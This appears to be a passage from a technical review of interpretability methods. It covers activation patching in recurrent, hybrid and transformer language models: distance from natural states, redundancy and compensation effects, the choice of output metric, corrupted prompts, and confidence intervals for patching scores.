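To track how far a patched state is from natural states over time, a researcher can run many ordinary texts with the same tokens after the patch point and save their states at each step. The researcher can then divide the patched state's distance from its nearest saved state by the typical distance for natural states held out of the collection. If held-out states typically lie 2 units from their nearest saved state and the patched state lies 5 units away, the ratio is 2.5.

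When states have thousands of entries, even natural ones lie far apart, so the nearest natural state can be a crude reference for judging an altered one. Grant and colleagues describe alternatives, including one that fits a flat surface to a group of neighbouring natural states and measures how far the altered state lies from that surface. They apply such measures to individual activations, but a researcher could calculate them at every step after a patch.

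Any measure of the distance between a patched state and natural states has to include the states of all layers and the convolution buffers in one calculation. Suppose natural runs give two layers the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a swap in one layer produces (1, −1). Each layer's value is natural by itself, but the pair is 2 units from either natural pair.

The ratio can return to 1 for two reasons. The patch's effect may have faded, returning the model to the recipient's original run, or the model may have incorporated the new information and settled into a state that resembles the donor's. Plotting the distance to each run distinguishes these cases. If the model's answer changes only while the ratio is high, the result is weak evidence about how the model works on ordinary text.

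### Training a swap to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues propose a correction that changes how DAS learns its subspace. Suppose a swap should put a counting network in its response phase with a count of 5. They average natural states with that count and phase, and call the result a counterfactual latent vector. Training then penalises the patched state for its distance from this vector and for pointing in a different direction, as well as for producing the wrong output, as usual.

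In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training used only the new penalty, applied only to the directions that affect the output. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The subspaces also transferred better to classes outside the training set, which is probably the best evidence that staying close to natural states is useful.

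The method needs natural examples of the intended combination. If the combination never occurs, there is nothing to average. The original data for the Llama experiment contained few examples, so the researchers had to generate suitable sequences. They point out that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating an unnatural route but doesn't eliminate it. For a recurrent model, it would make sense to apply the penalty at several steps after the swap, because a state that starts close to natural ones can still drift away.

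### When either of two paths is enough

Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which removing an important part has little effect. Suppose a hybrid model carries a fact to the end of the prompt through both a recurrent layer and an attention layer, and either path is sufficient. Let $a$ and $b$ represent the two paths, each equal to 1 if the path is intact and 0 if it is removed, and let the logit difference between the right and wrong answers be $4\max(a,b) - 2$.

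| Recurrent path | Attention path | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 2 | Right |
| Removed | Intact | 2 | Right |
| Intact | Removed | 2 | Right |
| Removed | Removed | −2 | Wrong |

Removing either path alone has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 4. A researcher who removed only one path at a time would conclude that neither contributes anything.

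Testing every pair takes a lot of compute. Mamba-2.8b has 64 layers, which gives 2,016 pairs of layers, or 204,480 pairs of layer-token positions if the prompt has ten tokens. Denoising can narrow the search, since components that score high when restored but near zero when corrupted are good candidates for joint ablation.

The table doesn't show whether both paths always carry the fact or whether one starts carrying it only after the other is removed. To find out, a researcher has to record the second path's output with the first path intact and with it removed.

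### Evidence of compensation

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two effects of each layer at the last token in Chinchilla 7B, a transformer, on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the predicted word's logit through the residual stream, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls after resample ablation of the layer, when later layers can change in response.

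In most layers, ablation lowered the predicted word's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though it also deprived later layers of their input. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Under ablation, a layer that directly adds 2.0 would therefore appear to add only about 0.6.

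This result concerns whole layers in one model, but dropout can't explain it, because Chinchilla was trained without dropout. Earlier researchers suspected that this training method, which randomly disables parts of the network, was why models learn to compensate.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect that doesn't depend on ablation. In five of seven transformer families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the one the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, and the second layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the first layer's contribution. If a layer adds 1.0 to a logit and the next normally subtracts 0.3 in response, removing the first layer lowers the logit by only 0.7, even though no other component has taken over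 its function. The effect was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it isn't universal even among transformers.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* tests for alternative routes directly. For 2,000 facts in each of two transformers, the researchers looked for a set of layers that could process the subject's name well enough for the model to answer correctly. Each layer they skipped received activations from a different subject. They then repeated the search without limiting how deep the set could go, and found a different working set for 80.1% of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B.

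In Llama, the alternative sets finished at layer 14 on average, while the original ones finished between layers 4 and 5. The later endpoint depends partly on the intervention, since it moved to layer 18 on average when skipped layers received the current subject's latest representation instead of another subject's. The experiment shows that the model can retrieve the fact in several ways, but it is unclear whether it does so on ordinary text.

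For recurrent models and hybrids, the evidence is less direct. In Zeng and colleagues' hybrid, later attention layers made up for a missing group of Gated DeltaNet layers. There is spare capacity in Jiang and Zhang's two sets of Mamba-2 heads and in the layers that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove from mamba-370m. Neither finding shows whether a component responds to damage or was already doing the same work.

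The comparison of direct and total effects would carry over easily to Mamba at the last token, because Mamba's layers also add their outputs to a residual stream. It wouldn't work for a state at an earlier token, which has no direct route to the final prediction. A researcher could instead remove that state from one layer and hold the other layers' later states at their clean values. If this does more damage than removing the state alone, the other layers were compensating for the removal.

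### Three measures, three rankings

The choice of output measure can also affect which component looks important. Suppose a researcher removes three components, one at a time, and tests each ablation on two prompts. The model is confident about the first prompt and nearly undecided about the second. Each entry gives the probabilities of the right answer and its main rival. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many other words.

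| Removed | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Loss in probability | Loss in logit difference | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.40 | | | |
| A | 0.45 / 0.025 | 0.225 / 0.20 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 50 points |

Component A ranks first by probability, B by logit difference and C by accuracy. Removing A halves the probabilities of both sports, so A might supply the information that the answer is a sport. B helps the model choose between the two. C has a small effect that happens to change the model's answer when the two sports are nearly tied. The logit difference is the right measure for finding where the model distinguishes Jordan from Pelé, but it can't detect A.

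Accuracy is the least sensitive measure when a model is confident, as in Zeng and colleagues' retrieval test.

Probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run already gives that answer a probability of 0.02, a harmful patch can't lower it by more than 0.02, but halving the probability lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69. This may be why Zhang and Nanda, using ordinary replacement prompts, found two known harmful attention heads in GPT-2 Small with the logit difference but only one of them with probability. A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the full output distribution with that of the clean run. It would detect all three components in the table, but it doesn't show which of them help the model choose between the two sports.

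### What a corrupted prompt can reveal

Patching between two prompts can only find components that respond to the difference between them. Suppose the clean prompt mentions "John and Mary" and then says that John gave something away, so the answer is "Mary", the name mentioned second. Heimersheim and Nanda compare several ways to corrupt such a prompt. Making Mary the giver changes the answer to "John", the name mentioned first. If the names in the opening are also swapped, the answer is still "John", but it is now the name mentioned second. A component that records only whether the answer was mentioned first or second has the same value in the clean prompt and this last version, so patching between them can't detect it.

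One recommendation is to use small prompt changes for exploration and varied prompts for confirming a circuit. A small change leaves more of the context intact, which makes it easier for one restored component to bring back the answer. But a circuit that passes this narrow test may depend on a part of the context that never changed.

Adding noise to the subject's name avoids having to choose a second prompt, but it can create unnatural activations. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacement subjects on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement subjects, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out. On the naming task, noise made one early attention head appear to hurt performance, although earlier work had shown that the head helps.

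The peak that Meng and colleagues found by adding noise in a transformer is therefore not a fair reference for the effects that Sharma and colleagues found by replacing subjects in Mamba. Sharma and colleagues' own comparison of Mamba with Pythia is a better reference.

### How certain is an average effect?

A patching score is usually an average over a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a different number. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats, recalculate the average, and repeat the process many times. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), a patching study, reports 95% intervals from 1,000 resamplings of its source prompts.

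Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses intervals with stronger guarantees. For scores between 0 and 1 on $n$ independent prompts, the average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.14, so a measured recovery of 0.40 is compatible with anything from 0.26 to 0.54. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. Someone who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin, which is 0.26 at 100 prompts in Asiaee's simplest version.

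A more efficient version accounts for how much the scores vary. Asiaee tested both versions on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. After 2,000 prompts, the simple version's margin was about 0.07 and the efficient version's was about 0.005. The efficient version needed 102 prompts to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the simple version.

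Searching many places for an effect also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 640 combinations of layer and token at the 5% level, about 32 will look significant even if none has an effect. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of tests, which widens the fixed-sample margin at 100 prompts from 0.14 to 0.23. Another solution is to choose the best layer on one set of prompts and measure its effect on a different set.

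Asiaee's formula requires bounded scores, so he sets recoveries below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This can hide harmful effects. If a patch scores 0.4 on half of the prompts and −0.4 on the other half, its average effect is 0, but the adjusted average is 0.2. A narrow interval around 0.2 would therefore be misleading. Rescaling a wider range, such as −1 to 1, would preserve the negative scores but would widen the margin.

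Prompts that share a template or relation aren't fully independent. Sharma and colleagues' 400 facts came from only six relations, so resampling individual facts gives little evidence about whether the result would hold for a seventh. Similarly, a confidence interval computed over prompts doesn't account for differences between training runs, such as the ones Arora and colleagues found in small Mamba models.

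### Stating the quantity behind a claim

An interval is useful only if it is clear what the average is over. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified image classifier kept 256 of the original's 512 hidden units. He swapped units between pairs of images in both networks and checked whether their predictions still agreed. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% when it had a 50% chance. These figures measure the simplified network's faithfulness under two different sets of interventions, so neither can be reported as its overall faithfulness.

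In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should specify the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that define it, and the explanations their evidence can't tell apart. They distinguish claims about correlation, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened on a particular input. For example, if a classifier can predict from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there. If changing the layer changes the refusal rate, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that it is the only refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompts.

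Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's name replacements show that editing the input to layer 39's recurrence can change which name the model prefers on their templates. Layer 39 may be the only store of names, the edit may override a second copy elsewhere, or the layer may pass names on without keeping them for long, so the result alone does not establish that layer 39 stores names. Removing the layer's state, looking for copies in other layers and varying the time of the edit would help distinguish these explanations.

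A researcher can check a claim about a specific activation edit by rerunning the same prompt with the edit. For such claims, Joshi and colleagues' view that claims about particular inputs are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too pessimistic. McGrath and colleagues similarly point out that the complete causal structure of a neural network is known, down to its individual parameters. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To say what an LSTM would have predicted if it had "taken the subject to be plural", a researcher must first decide which change to its hidden and cell states counts as doing so, and several different changes may produce the same verb.
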